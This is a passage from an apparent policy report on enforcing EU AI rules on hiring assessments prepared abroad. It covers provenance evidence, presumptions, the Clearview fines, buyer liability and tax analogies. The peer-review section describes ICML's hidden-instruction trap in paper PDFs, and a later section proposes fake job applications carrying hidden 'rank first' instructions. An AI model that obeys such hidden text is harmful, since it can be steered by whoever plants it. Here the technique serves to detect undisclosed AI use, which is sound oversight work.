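| Evidence | What it can prove | Main cost | How a contractor gets around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A marked model probably worked on the text | Almost none | Uses an unmarked model, or sends only names |
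| Signed label | Who issued the file, and that it is unchanged | Almost none | Copies the names into a new file |
| Log with fingerprints | What the contractor recorded at the time | Data protection, access rights | Records false entries from the start |
| Signed statement from a chip | Which program ran in the sealed area | Suitable hardware, slightly slower runs | Extracts the key, or runs another model elsewhere |
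| Cryptographic proof | That a given model produced a given output | Minutes of computing for each score | Runs another model elsewhere |

None of these methods can show that the contractor consulted no other model. The contractor could run an approved model to produce the record, rank the applicants with a different one, and pass that ranking off as its recruiters' corrections. A recruiter could also photograph a CV and ask a chatbot about it on a phone.

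How much this matters depends on what the rule requires. If the rule only requires that an approved model make the ranking, the inspector can compare the recorded output with the list that reached Lyon. If they match, any other model either had no influence or produced the same ranking. The contractor would also have to fix its instructions to the approved model in advance, because otherwise it could try ten versions and record only the one whose result it liked. If the contractor claims that people did the work, the inspector needs proof that no AI took part, which no record can provide.

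### AI use hidden behind human work

Secret use of AI in work that people sell as their own is easier to study in other fields. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. In a 2025 follow-up, Veselovsky and colleagues found a share of around 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use it and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

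These workers were paid by the task, and recruiters whom a contractor pays per file have a similar reason to save time. The contractor's director could sign an honest statement that people rank the applicants, unaware that a third of the staff paste CVs into a chatbot. Legally requiring only the contractor's statement would not reveal this, and neither would logs from the contractor's own software.

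Scientific peer review is a closer comparison, because reviewers, like recruiters, give a judgement that other people rely on. ICML, a large machine learning conference, set two rules for its 2026 reviewers in its *LLM Policy*. Policy A bars language models at every stage of reviewing, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B lets reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said either was fine.

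According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers checked by hiding an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper, where a human reader would not see it. The instruction was for any language model to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. A person then looked at every review the method flagged.

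The organisers found 795 reviews that broke Policy A, written by 506 reviewers. That is about 1% of all reviews, including those under Policy B, so the share among Policy A reviews must be higher. The conference rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers, who were reviewing as part of submitting their own work. The organisers calculate a 1 in 10,000 chance that they wrongly flagged even one Policy A review.

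The method misses far more cases than it wrongly flags. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time. But the trick was public knowledge for nearly the whole review period, and a reviewer could defeat it by rewriting the text. Agarwal and colleagues write that it may catch only the most careless use, where someone gives the PDF to a model and copies the answer. These reviewers had agreed to the ban and some lost papers over it, while a foreign contractor's staff have less to lose.

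ICLR, another large machine learning conference, allows AI in reviewing but requires reviewers to disclose it. Pangram, a company that sells detection software, estimated that AI had written 21% of ICLR's 2026 reviews. That figure isn't directly comparable to ICML's 1%, because the conferences had different rules and Pangram judged the style of the text.

Detection software, which needs no watermark, could also check the contractor's written notes. Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared several detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* and found large differences. Only Pangram's could keep false alarms to 0.5% without missing much AI text. The drafters of the EU's Code judged in June 2026 that detection without marks was not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

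Even a good detector of AI-written text gives only weak evidence about a single note, so an inspector should test a year's notes together. If human recruiters wrote all 5,000 notes in a year, a detector with a 0.5% false alarm rate would flag about 25 of them. If it flagged 3,000, false alarms would be an unlikely explanation. The inspector can't run this test if the contractor sends only names and not the notes.

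In that case, an authority could combine the ICML method with the fictitious applications suggested earlier, hiding in each one an instruction to rank the applicant first. Suppose it submits one application for each of three vacancies, and each vacancy has 100 applicants. Even if the fictitious applicants were no worse than the rest, the chance of all three reaching a five-name shortlist would be 5% × 5% × 5%, or 1 in 8,000. If all three were shortlisted, that would be strong evidence that a machine made the lists and nobody read the files. If none were, the authority would have learned little, because the contractor may strip out hidden text or use a model that ignores it.

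### A presumption in place of proof

Trade law deals with a similar problem. The United States bars imports made with forced labour, but its inspectors cannot investigate freely in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where they suspect it most. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, customs officers presume that any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list, were made with forced labour. An importer can get an exception only with "clear and convincing evidence" that the goods were not. It can also try to show that the law does not apply because the goods have no connection to Xinjiang or a listed company.

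By mid-2025, US customs had used the Act to stop more than 16,000 shipments worth about $3.7 billion, and had refused entry to around 10,000 of them. Most of the goods by value came from Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, which suggests that officers can trace Chinese materials through factories in other countries. The United States imports more than $3 trillion of goods a year, so the detentions affected a tiny share of imports. The figures don't measure how many importers changed suppliers to avoid the risk.

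In *Over-Exposed*, Crawford and Murphy (2023) found evidence of displacement. Some large solar manufacturers had set up separate supply lines for the American market while still using materials from Xinjiang in products for other countries. Labels were also unreliable. In 2024, two testing companies, Applied DNA Sciences and Stratum Reservoir, reported traces of Xinjiang cotton in 19% of the items they had tested from American and other retailers. More than half of those items were labelled as American cotton. Both companies sell such tests, so they have an interest in the result.

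The laboratories could contradict the labels because cotton keeps a chemical trace of where it grew. A shortlist has no such trace, so a presumption about decisions would depend more on paperwork, which is the part of the trade system that importers can most easily falsify.

### A presumption for decisions prepared abroad

An equivalent rule would widen the presumption suggested earlier for very cheap shortlists. Any assessment of applicants prepared abroad would count as the output of a high-risk AI system unless the Lyon firm could show otherwise. The rule would also need to treat the firm as the deployer, because otherwise an inspector could prove AI use and still find no one in France with legal duties.

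Some parts of the American law have no counterpart here. Customs officers can hold a container at a port, but a shortlist arrives by email and the job may be filled within a week, so the authority would have to inspect the firm's files afterwards and fine the firm. The American law also singles out one region and a list of companies, but no country is known for disguised AI rankings. The trigger would have to be something an inspector can see in Lyon, such as a missing record or the warning signs from the reporting form.

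The cost to honest firms depends on what triggers the presumption. In the earlier example, 1,000 firms reported that foreign staff assessed their applicants without AI, and 50 of the reports were false. If every firm had to rebut the presumption with a blind sample costing €2,000, the total would be €2 million, or €40,000 for each false report. If the presumption applied only to the 47 firms with both a low fee and fast delivery, rebuttals would cost at most €94,000, or about €3,400 for each of the 28 false reports among them. Nineteen honest firms would still have to pay for a sample.

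A firm whose contractor does use AI can accept the presumption instead of rebutting it, and the two can then comply with the high-risk rules, as lawmakers wanted. An agency whose people do all the work has no AI system to document, so it has to rebut the presumption. The cost of the evidence therefore matters most for such an agency.

European human rights law permits some presumptions of this kind. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), a customs case, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that French law could presume a man responsible for the smuggled drugs in a trunk he had collected, provided the presumption stayed within reasonable limits and left him a real chance to defend himself. A firm that could never produce the required evidence because its supplier refused to cooperate might argue that it had no such chance. The authority could answer that the firm chose the supplier and could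 have made access to the records a term of the contract.

A rule that applied only to foreign contractors would also invite complaints of discrimination from trading partners, and it would not cover a contractor in Marseille that disguises its AI in the same way. Applying the presumption to all outsourced assessments would solve both problems, but a larger number of honest firms would have to keep records.

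Contractors would soon learn to produce whatever evidence defeated the presumption, much as Chilean multinationals apparently did when they paid advisers to document their transfer prices. Recruiters could fake even the blind sample by secretly using the AI when they are supposed to be working without it. Their lists would then match its ranking almost perfectly, and it would look as though the AI had no influence on them. To prevent this, someone independent would have to watch them work.

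## Penalising a firm that is out of reach

A presumption helps an authority prove a breach, but if the duties fall on a contractor abroad, the authority still has to make that contractor pay. European data protection authorities have been trying since 2022 to make one American AI company pay.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI collects photographs of faces from the public internet and has a database of tens of billions of images, according to the Upper Tribunal's decision in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A police force or security agency uploads a photograph and gets back similar faces with related data, which can help to identify the person.

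Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 under the GDPR. France later added €5.2 million because the company sent no proof that it had complied, according to IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*. The Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. The privacy group noyb puts the EU total at roughly €100 million and says that Clearview challenged none of these decisions.

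Clearview had not paid any of the fines by April 2025, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon. Greece sent its penalty notice through its consulate in New York, but nobody from Clearview came to receive it. Italy's state lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm. The Greek authority told Solomon that it could not register the fine for collection because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. No treaty obliges the United States to collect such fines, and many countries do not recognise foreign administrative penalties.

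The EU authorities found the breach, proved it and brought it under the GDPR, which covers three of the four chances in the model of the firm's choice. The fourth, the chance of collecting the penalty, was close to zero, so the chance of enforcement was too.

A firm can be slow to pay a fine even when it is within a regulator's reach. Ireland's data protection authority has levied about €4.5 billion in fines but received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), because a court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable. Google and Meta have Irish offices and assets, so Ireland can collect once the court cases end.

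Clearview did fight in Britain, where the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined it £7.5 million in May 2022. The dispute there concerns whether the law applies at all:

- In October 2023 a first tribunal ruled that the ICO had no power to act. Clearview's activities fell within the law's territorial reach, but the tribunal put them outside the kinds of activity that the law regulates.
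- In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. It held that the law covers a foreign company whose data processing is "related to" monitoring by someone else, such as its customers.
- In October 2026 the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge. One of its arguments, according to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, is that services to foreign states fall outside British data protection law. No judgment seems to have followed by early December.

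The second ruling would help an authority against a vendor that sells scores and leaves the decisions to its clients. Even if it stands, the first tribunal must still decide whether the fine was justified, and the ICO would then have to collect it from a company in New York.

Some authorities and campaigners have turned to the people who run Clearview. The Dutch regulator began investigating in 2024 whether it could fine the directors personally. According to PPC Land, its test is that directors are liable if they knowingly let violations continue that they have the power to stop. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. If convicted, the managers could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe. Neither step seems to have led to a penalty against a director so far.

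American law has had more effect on Clearview. People who sued under an Illinois biometric privacy law obtained a settlement that their lawyers valued at more than $50 million, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that a federal appeals court has since vacated the settlement, partly because its benefits were "meager". Clearview still had to negotiate with the plaintiffs, which it never did with the Greek authority.

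Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, but the contractor in arrangement C has one in Lyon. A French authority can therefore act against that customer even if the contractor is out of reach.

### A representative with duties of its own

The AI Act requires a foreign provider to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it makes a high-risk system available on the EU market. The representative has to check that the technical documentation exists, keep a copy for ten years and give it to an authority on request. If the provider breaks the Act, the representative must give up the role and inform the authority. An authority can fine a representative for neglecting these duties, up to the same ceiling of €15 million or 3%, but the representative is not liable for the provider's own fines.

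South Korea's AI Basic Act requires foreign AI companies without a Korean office to appoint a domestic agent if they have at least 1 trillion won (about €600 million) in total annual revenue, 10 billion won in AI service revenue or a million daily users in Korea. If the agent breaks the rules, the law treats this as a breach by the company. The fine for not appointing an agent is at most 30 million won (about €18,000).

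A firm that ignores fines can also ignore the GDPR's duty to appoint a representative. Clearview never appointed one. The Dutch authority simply counted this as another violation, according to *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities.

The AI Act's representative requirement also misses most of the Lyon arrangements. The vendor in arrangement B sells scores and never makes its system available on the EU market, so it apparently needs no representative. A foreign firm that only uses a system, as a deployer, needs none either. Lawmakers could close both gaps by forbidding the Lyon firm to buy assessments from a foreign vendor that has no representative, which an inspector could check in Lyon.

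### Making the buyer liable

In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using Clearview, and did not need to collect anything in New York. After fining Clearview, the Dutch regulator warned Dutch organisations that they could face penalties too. Its chairman said that Clearview's breach "makes using the services of Clearview illegal", according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million and may impose penalties*. Such pressure may help explain why Clearview has no declared customers in the EU. But European faces apparently remain in its database, because Clearview collects them without involving any European customer.

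For hiring, lawmakers could treat any firm that acts on an outsourced ranking as its deployer. This would remove most of the doubt about whether the rule covers the Lyon firm, and the firm has a bank account in France. Compared with the base case of the earlier model, it might raise the chance of bringing the arrangement under the rule from 0.5 to 0.9 and the chance of collection from 0.6 to 0.95. The enforcement chance would then be

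0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 17%

which is nearly three times the original 6%. It still would not deter the Lyon firm if the fine were its only loss. At 17%, the maximum fine of €600,000 means an expected loss of about €103,000, and the firm gains €250,000 by going offshore. It would need to risk about €1.5 million in total. The low ceiling for smaller firms therefore matters even when collection is certain.

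Arrangement D needs a different rule, because the parent makes the decision and the Lyon firm only carries it out. EU competition law offers a precedent. In *Sumal* (C-882/19, 2021), the CJEU held that the victim of a cartel can claim damages from a subsidiary for its parent's breach, if the two form one economic unit and the subsidiary's business is linked to the breach. No court has decided whether the same reasoning applies to the AI Act.

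Strict liability would also apply to a client whose contractor lied to it. A defence for firms that asked for records and checked them would protect careful clients. The careless client in arrangement C would still lose the advantage that the Commission's guidelines may now give it.

### Withholding payment

The United States used the threat of withheld payments to make foreign banks identify their American customers. Under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 (FATCA), anyone paying interest or dividends from American sources to a foreign bank must hold back 30% unless the bank has agreed to report those customers or its country has an agreement with the United States that covers it.

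Suppose a Swiss bank holds $1 billion of American bonds that pay 4% interest. The charge would take $12 million of the $40 million in interest it earns each year, even if it had only a few American customers with small accounts. Reporting those customers would cost the bank less than paying the charge. More than 100 governments made agreements with the United States, many of them because their own privacy laws would have stopped their banks from complying.

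The same charge on the Lyon firm's contractor would do little. Withholding 30% of its €50,000 fee would take €15,000, but the contractor could raise the fee to about €71,000 and receive as much as before. The extra €21,000 is less than a tenth of what the Lyon firm gains from the arrangement. FATCA works because the charge applies to all the bank's American income, which is unrelated to the accounts it might hide. A similar charge could put a lot of income at risk for a vendor with hundreds of European clients, but a contractor with one French client has no other European income to lose.

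### Exclusion from the market

An authority that cannot fine a foreign company may still be able to stop it from selling. In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and around the same time DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. App stores are convenient for enforcement because few companies run them and those companies have offices in Europe.

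Exclusion needs an authority that is willing to act. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that build face databases by scraping images indiscriminately. PimEyes, a face search engine that anyone can use, offers German customers a subscription at €32.90 a month. Solomon reports that the company is believed to be registered in Belize, and that it denies processing biometric data. *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (Koever, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Germany did not name an authority to enforce the ban until the summer of 2026. By October the authority had received one complaint about PimEyes and would not comment on any proceedings. PimEyes, unlike Clearview, has paying customers in Germany, so an authority could try to act on the payment firms and search engines that connect it to them.

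A contractor that sells only shortlists has no app for an authority to remove. The authority could forbid French firms from using the contractor, but its owner could reopen under another name within days.

### Cloud companies and the chip rule

The contractor in arrangement C may rent its computing from a large cloud company that also does business in France. An authority could order the cloud company to identify the customer, preserve the customer's logs or end its service. This works only once the authority has a name. Requiring cloud companies to search for hidden hiring tools would have the same weaknesses as requiring AI companies to report customers who process job applications.

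The United States has tried to control computing abroad by regulating the owners of the chips. Its export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. These data centres need American chips, which gives the United States leverage over them that it lacks over their Chinese customers.

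The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. This worst-case forecast does not show how many Chinese companies have lost access or found another supplier.

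A hiring contractor would probably escape notice under a similar rule because it needs so little computing. If a model uses 3,000 tokens to process each of the Lyon firm's 100,000 applications, a year's work comes to 300 million tokens. One chip handling 2,000 tokens a second would finish in under two days. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, which is why controls on computing work better for rules on building models than for rules on using them.

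### A minimum tax that needs no detection

The global minimum tax, which the OECD calls Pillar Two, reduces what the scanner group gains from moving profit, whatever the royalty, so an inspector doesn't have to show that the royalty was too high. According to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, multinational groups with revenue over €750 million must pay at least 15% on their income in each country where they operate.

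The larger version of the scanner group, with sales of €800 million, is big enough to be covered. Its affiliate in the 5% country earns €240 million and pays €12 million in tax. At 15% the tax would be €36 million, so the group owes a top-up of €24 million. (The rules allow a deduction for staff and equipment, which would be tiny for an affiliate with one or two employees.)

Three rules determine who collects it, in this order:

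1. The low-tax country can charge the top-up itself, through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it does not, the country of the group's parent company charges the parent. This is the income inclusion rule.
3. If the parent's country has not adopted the rules either, other countries where the group operates collect the money from its affiliates there. This is the undertaxed profits rule.

The third rule divides the top-up between the participating countries, half by their share of the group's employees and half by their share of its buildings and equipment. Suppose these countries are France, with 300 employees and €60 million of equipment, and Spain, with 100 employees and €40 million. France has 75% of the employees and 60% of the equipment, so it collects 67.5% of the top-up.

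| Who has adopted the rules | Who collects the €24 million |
|---|---|
| The 5% country | The 5% country |
| The parent's country, but not the 5% country | The parent's country |
| Only France and Spain | France €16.2 million, Spain €7.8 million |

The minimum tax cuts the group's saving from €48 million to €24 million a year. Some saving remains because the group's home country taxes profit at 25% and the minimum is 15%. If the home rate were 15%, moving the profit would save nothing. In the two-country model of profit shifting, halving the tax gap halves the share of profit that a firm moves.

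The order of collection also changes a haven's incentives. A haven that charges no top-up tax attracts little extra business from the groups covered, since another country will collect the tax instead. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda now expect large gains in revenue, according to a Financial Times report that Speck (2026) quotes in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*. Guernsey's treasury lead said that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax. These early signs come from governments with a reason to sound confident, and they show that havens are collecting the tax, but not that groups are shifting less profit. Speck also quotes John Vella of Oxford University, who expects the longer-term effects to become clear only over the next few years.

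### The exemption for American groups

The United States withdrew from the agreement in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the top-ups. In January 2026 the 147 participating countries and territories adopted a compromise. For financial years from 1 January 2026, it exempts groups with an American parent from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules, on the grounds that American law already taxes their domestic and foreign profits enough (Mayer Brown, 2026). These groups still owe domestic top-up taxes in countries that charge them, according to RSM.

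If the scanner group were American, only the first row of the table would still apply. The United States would tax the haven profit under its own minimum tax, but neither France nor Spain could collect a top-up. A haven could stop charging American groups its top-up without losing the money to another country, so it would have less reason to collect it.

The compromise recognises another country's rules. According to Grant Thornton, a country qualifies if its tax regime has similar policy objectives, overlapping scope and a complementary effect. Other countries may apply, but only the United States has qualified so far. Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026) adds that the participating countries will reassess the arrangement by 2029.

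### What an AI equivalent would be

An AI rule modelled on a minimum tax would apply the home country's duties to every decision about a person there, wherever the decision is prepared, unless the home authority has recognised the foreign jurisdiction's rules as equivalent. The AI Act's output rule does part of this, because it covers foreign vendors. But it applies only to the output of an AI system, so an authority still has to prove that one was used.

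To avoid that step, some duties would have to apply to human shortlists as well. The Lyon firm might have to test every year whether its shortlists disadvantage women or older applicants, tell applicants who assessed them, and have its own recruiters re-examine a sample of rejections. The duties would apply whether or not its contractor used AI, so the firm would gain nothing by describing the work as human. If these duties made up €200,000 of the €300,000 the firm could save by going offshore, its net gain would fall from €250,000 to €50,000. At the maximum fine of €600,000, the break-even chance of enforcement would fall from 42% to about 8%, well below the 17% under buyer liability.

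Recognition would spare firms from doing the same work twice. If the Commission accepted South Korea's rules, a contractor in Seoul that met them could satisfy the matching European duties. The EU already does this for personal data, which can flow freely to countries whose protection it has judged adequate. But courts can overturn recognition, and the CJEU has struck down two such arrangements with the United States after challenges by Schrems. The exemption for American groups suggests that a powerful country can also obtain recognition by threatening to retaliate.

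The comparison with tax has limits. A late correction does not help a rejected applicant, so the firm would have to do the extra work before it acted on the list. An agency whose recruiters read every file would also bear costs meant for users of AI, and some smaller firms might stop outsourcing to such agencies. A haven that joins the minimum tax gains revenue, whereas a country that adopts AI rules to win recognition gains only the business of firms that want to comply.

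### Help from other governments

Tax authorities can sometimes ask a foreign government to collect a debt for them. Under a 2010 directive, an EU member state must recover another member state's tax claim on request, as if the claim were its own. The OECD and Council of Europe's convention on mutual assistance in tax, which covers around 150 countries and territories, provides for exchanging information, serving documents and collecting tax. Countries may opt out of collection, and many have.

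The United States has opted out, but its treaties with Canada, Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Sweden commit it to help collect taxes. Those treaties generally exempt the collecting country's own citizens and companies, so France probably could not have used American tax officials to collect even an unpaid tax bill from Clearview.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, commits countries to cooperate and exchange information, but it has no procedure for serving a penalty notice abroad or collecting a fine. Enforcement is easier within the EU, because a contractor in Lisbon answers to a Portuguese authority that applies the same AI Act.

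According to Solomon, a study for the EU's data protection board suggested making formal agreements with regulators outside the EU and treating serious breaches like cross-border crimes. France's data protection authority has reportedly approached the US Federal Trade Commission about Clearview. Solomon expects such requests to meet more resistance under the current US administration, which regards foreign penalties on American technology companies as unfair.

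## The three measures applied to the same case

European authorities succeeded against Clearview at every step except collecting the fines. Reporting mandates, provenance requirements and substance tests all act on the earlier steps and do not help authorities collect penalties. In the model of the Lyon firm's choice, a reporting mandate mainly raises the chance that an authority finds the arrangement, a provenance requirement raises the chance that the authority proves AI use, and a substance test raises the chance that the authority brings the arrangement under the rule.

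### When the penalty is hard to collect

In the base case, the four chances (0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6) multiply to a 6% chance that enforcement succeeds. The firm gains €250,000 by going offshore and loses €5 million if enforcement succeeds, so it breaks even when that chance is 5%. If the duties fall on a contractor with no assets in Europe, the chance of collection drops from 0.6 to 0.1. The table shows the result if a measure raises the chance of its own step to 1.

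| Perfect measures | Enforcement chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | €50,000 |
| Substance test | 2% | €100,000 |
| Provenance requirement | 2% | €100,000 |
| Reporting mandate | 2.5% | €125,000 |
| Reporting and provenance | 5% | €250,000 |
| All three | 10% | €500,000 |

With perfect reporting, the firm expects to lose half of what it gains. With perfect provenance as well, its expected loss equals its gain. All three measures together would deter the firm, but only because the table assumes they work perfectly. If they instead raised the first three chances to 0.75 each, the chance of enforcement would be 4.2% and the firm would still go offshore.

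The numbers are illustrative. Because the chances are multiplied together, one low chance limits what the others can achieve, so an authority gains most by improving its weakest step. For example, raising the chance of collection from 0.1 to 0.2 does as much as raising the chance of discovery from 0.4 to 0.8.

Real disputes over algorithms show a similar pattern. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, coded 168 legal cases in which people or regulators challenged an algorithmic decision. Among the resolved cases, challengers succeeded in 1 of 11 when they got no evidence about the system and in 101 of 109 when they got some. Six cases against online platforms failed despite full access to the evidence, because an American law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability. Stewart warns that challengers with stronger cases may be more likely to obtain evidence, so the figures don't prove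 that access causes success. A single researcher also did all the coding.

The multiplication reduces the expected loss less if clients leave as soon as someone proves the hidden AI use. In the earlier example, the firm's expected loss of business was €400,000, whether or not an authority collected a fine. Perfect reporting would raise this to €1 million, so reporting and records could deter a firm whose clients care how it works.

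### The four arrangements in numbers

The weakest step differs between arrangements. Each cell in the table below gives an invented starting chance and the chance when all three measures work fairly well.

| Arrangement | Found | AI use proved | Under the rule | Penalty collected | Enforcement chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: own model on foreign servers | 0.4 → 0.8 | 0.8 → 0.9 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.95 | 27% → 62% |
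| B: scores from a foreign vendor | 0.4 → 0.8 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.3 | 5% → 19% |
| C: shortlists sold as human work | 0.4 → 0.8 | 0.3 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6% → 3.2% |
| D: hiring decisions by the foreign parent | 0.4 → 0.8 | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.5 → 0.7 | 0.6 | 6% → 30% |

Under A, the Lyon firm clearly has duties and has money in France, so a report that the system exists gives an inspector nearly everything needed to enforce the rules.

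The vendor in B sells its scores as AI scores, so a record adds little proof that AI was used. It is unclear who has duties when a lender or recruiter only buys a score. A substance test like the one in the SCHUFA ruling would remove much of that doubt, because it treats a score that nearly always settles the outcome as the decision.

Records help most under D. The parent company can say that its managers chose whom to hire, but a log would show whether they saw the ranking before choosing and how often they followed it. A large group also has more to lose than an unknown contractor by falsifying the log. A substance test is less useful, since the parent may have a real personnel department whose managers do make the hiring decisions.

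Arrangement C stays below the break-even point with all three measures in force. The contractor can still lie in the report and the log, and close before anyone collects a fine. If the Lyon firm were liable as the buyer, with a 95% chance of collection, the chance of enforcement would be about 30%. Even then, the expected loss from the maximum fine of €600,000 alone would be €182,000, less than the firm gains.

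### The measures side by side

| | Reporting mandate | Provenance requirement | Substance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles best | A, where the main difficulty is finding the system | D, where a large group keeps the records | B, where the score largely settles the decision |
| Misses | C, if the contractor denies using AI | C, if the contractor invents the record | D, if the parent's managers really choose |
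| Who bears the cost | Every firm above the size threshold, including those that use no AI | Vendors and contractors, who pass it on to clients | Authorities and courts, and firms close to the legal line |
| Likely wrong accusations | Honest agencies with low prices | Recruiters who used AI only to translate their notes | Agencies that rarely change a ranking because the model is good |
| Likely displacement | To contractors at home, or firms below the threshold | To unmarked models, and to lists without written reasons | To reviewers hired to sign |
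| Evidence from tax or trade | Strong for reports by banks, weak for firms' reports about themselves | Weak: sellers mislabelled cotton, and solar firms kept separate supply lines for America | Mixed: German firms responded to a court ruling, but haven substance laws had no obvious effect on total shifting |

The displacement entries are predictions, since nobody has yet applied these measures to AI decisions made abroad. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI while it is running, rates several tools as ready for a national regulator, including deployment licences and limits on where models run. But it warns that a determined firm can move its computing abroad instead of complying.

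### How the measures depend on one another

A report gives an inspector a reason to open a case, but without supporting records, the inspector has only forms on which every contractor denies using AI. International Tax Review's *Regulators not ready for the reality of DAC 6*, written before the EU's scheme-reporting rules applied, predicted that vague warning signs would lead firms to report too much, making it hard for officials to find the cases that mattered.

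Inspectors can use records as evidence only if they know whose to ask for and ask in time. A firm may lawfully delete its logs after six months, so a yearly report could arrive after they are gone.

The substance test makes the record legally relevant. Suppose a log shows that one recruiter approved 100 shortlists in ten minutes. The log is irrelevant if the law counts any signature as a human decision, but it nearly decides the case if the test is whether the ranking shaped the result.

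Finally, a presumption against firms without records gives them a reason to keep records. Without that presumption, a contractor that disguises its use of AI is safer keeping no log than keeping an honest one.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains the effect of a presumption by treating an audit as a statistical test. An auditor who presumes that a firm complies needs strong evidence to find a breach, while one who presumes a breach requires the firm to provide strong evidence that it complies. In arrangement C, evidence will usually be weak, so the presumption could decide most cases.

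Courts often favour the firm by default. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a Catch-22 in which challengers need the evidence to justify their request for it. In 21 of 24 American proceedings over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA samples, courts refused access. A common defence is that the AI played only a minor part. Canada's immigration department, for example, described its Chinook 3+ tool as merely an interface for officers, although the tool also showed them a risk score from another algorithm. The contractor in arrangement C would presumably say something similar.

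### Laws and proposals that combine measures

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) already combines several of these measures for drivers, couriers and other people who find work through apps. It covers work done in the Union wherever the platform is based. Platforms must give authorities figures on the people who work through them, explain their automated decision systems to those people, and have a person review decisions such as closing an account. If the facts suggest that a platform controls a worker, the worker is presumed to be an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so there is no record of results yet.

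Aguilar (2026), in *Addressing Regulatory Arbitrage in the AI Supply Chain*, proposes the directive as a model for American rules on offshore data workers. The directive would be harder to apply to hiring, because a courier knows which platform closed the account, while a rejected applicant may not know that a foreign contractor exists.

Colorado's new act includes an influence test and requires record-keeping. PolicyRisk's *Colorado SB26-189* reports that an organisation using a covered tool must keep its compliance records for three years after each decision, six times the AI Act's minimum for logs. Developers and deployers share liability for discrimination according to their fault. According to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a contract between them can't protect either one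 from liability that arises solely from its own actions. A Denver recruiter therefore couldn't use a contract to shift that liability onto a foreign vendor. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises the act for leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone and exempting many industries.

Researchers have proposed other combinations. *Red Teaming AI Policy* recommends that EU lawmakers clarify that an AI system stays covered when a firm combines it with human review or ordinary software, and suggests independent risk assessments. Both would help against a shortlist that a person had signed off, but only after an authority had found it. Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for courts, based partly on proportionality and reasonable alternatives. They argue that one kind of access can often replace another, so a challenger might learn enough from running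 test questions and reading user logs without seeing the model.

Stewart would let affected people resubmit their case with changed details and see whether the decision changes. For instance, an applicant in Lyon could change only their date of birth. This would work for the openly sold scores in arrangement B, but the contractor in C would deny having a system to test.

### The burden on lawful suppliers

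A 2025 European Commission staff paper says there are no reliable calculations of what compliance with the AI Act will cost. It repeats a 2021 estimate of about €10,000 for a high-risk system provider that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. That is far below the €400,000 at the top of the range that *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites.

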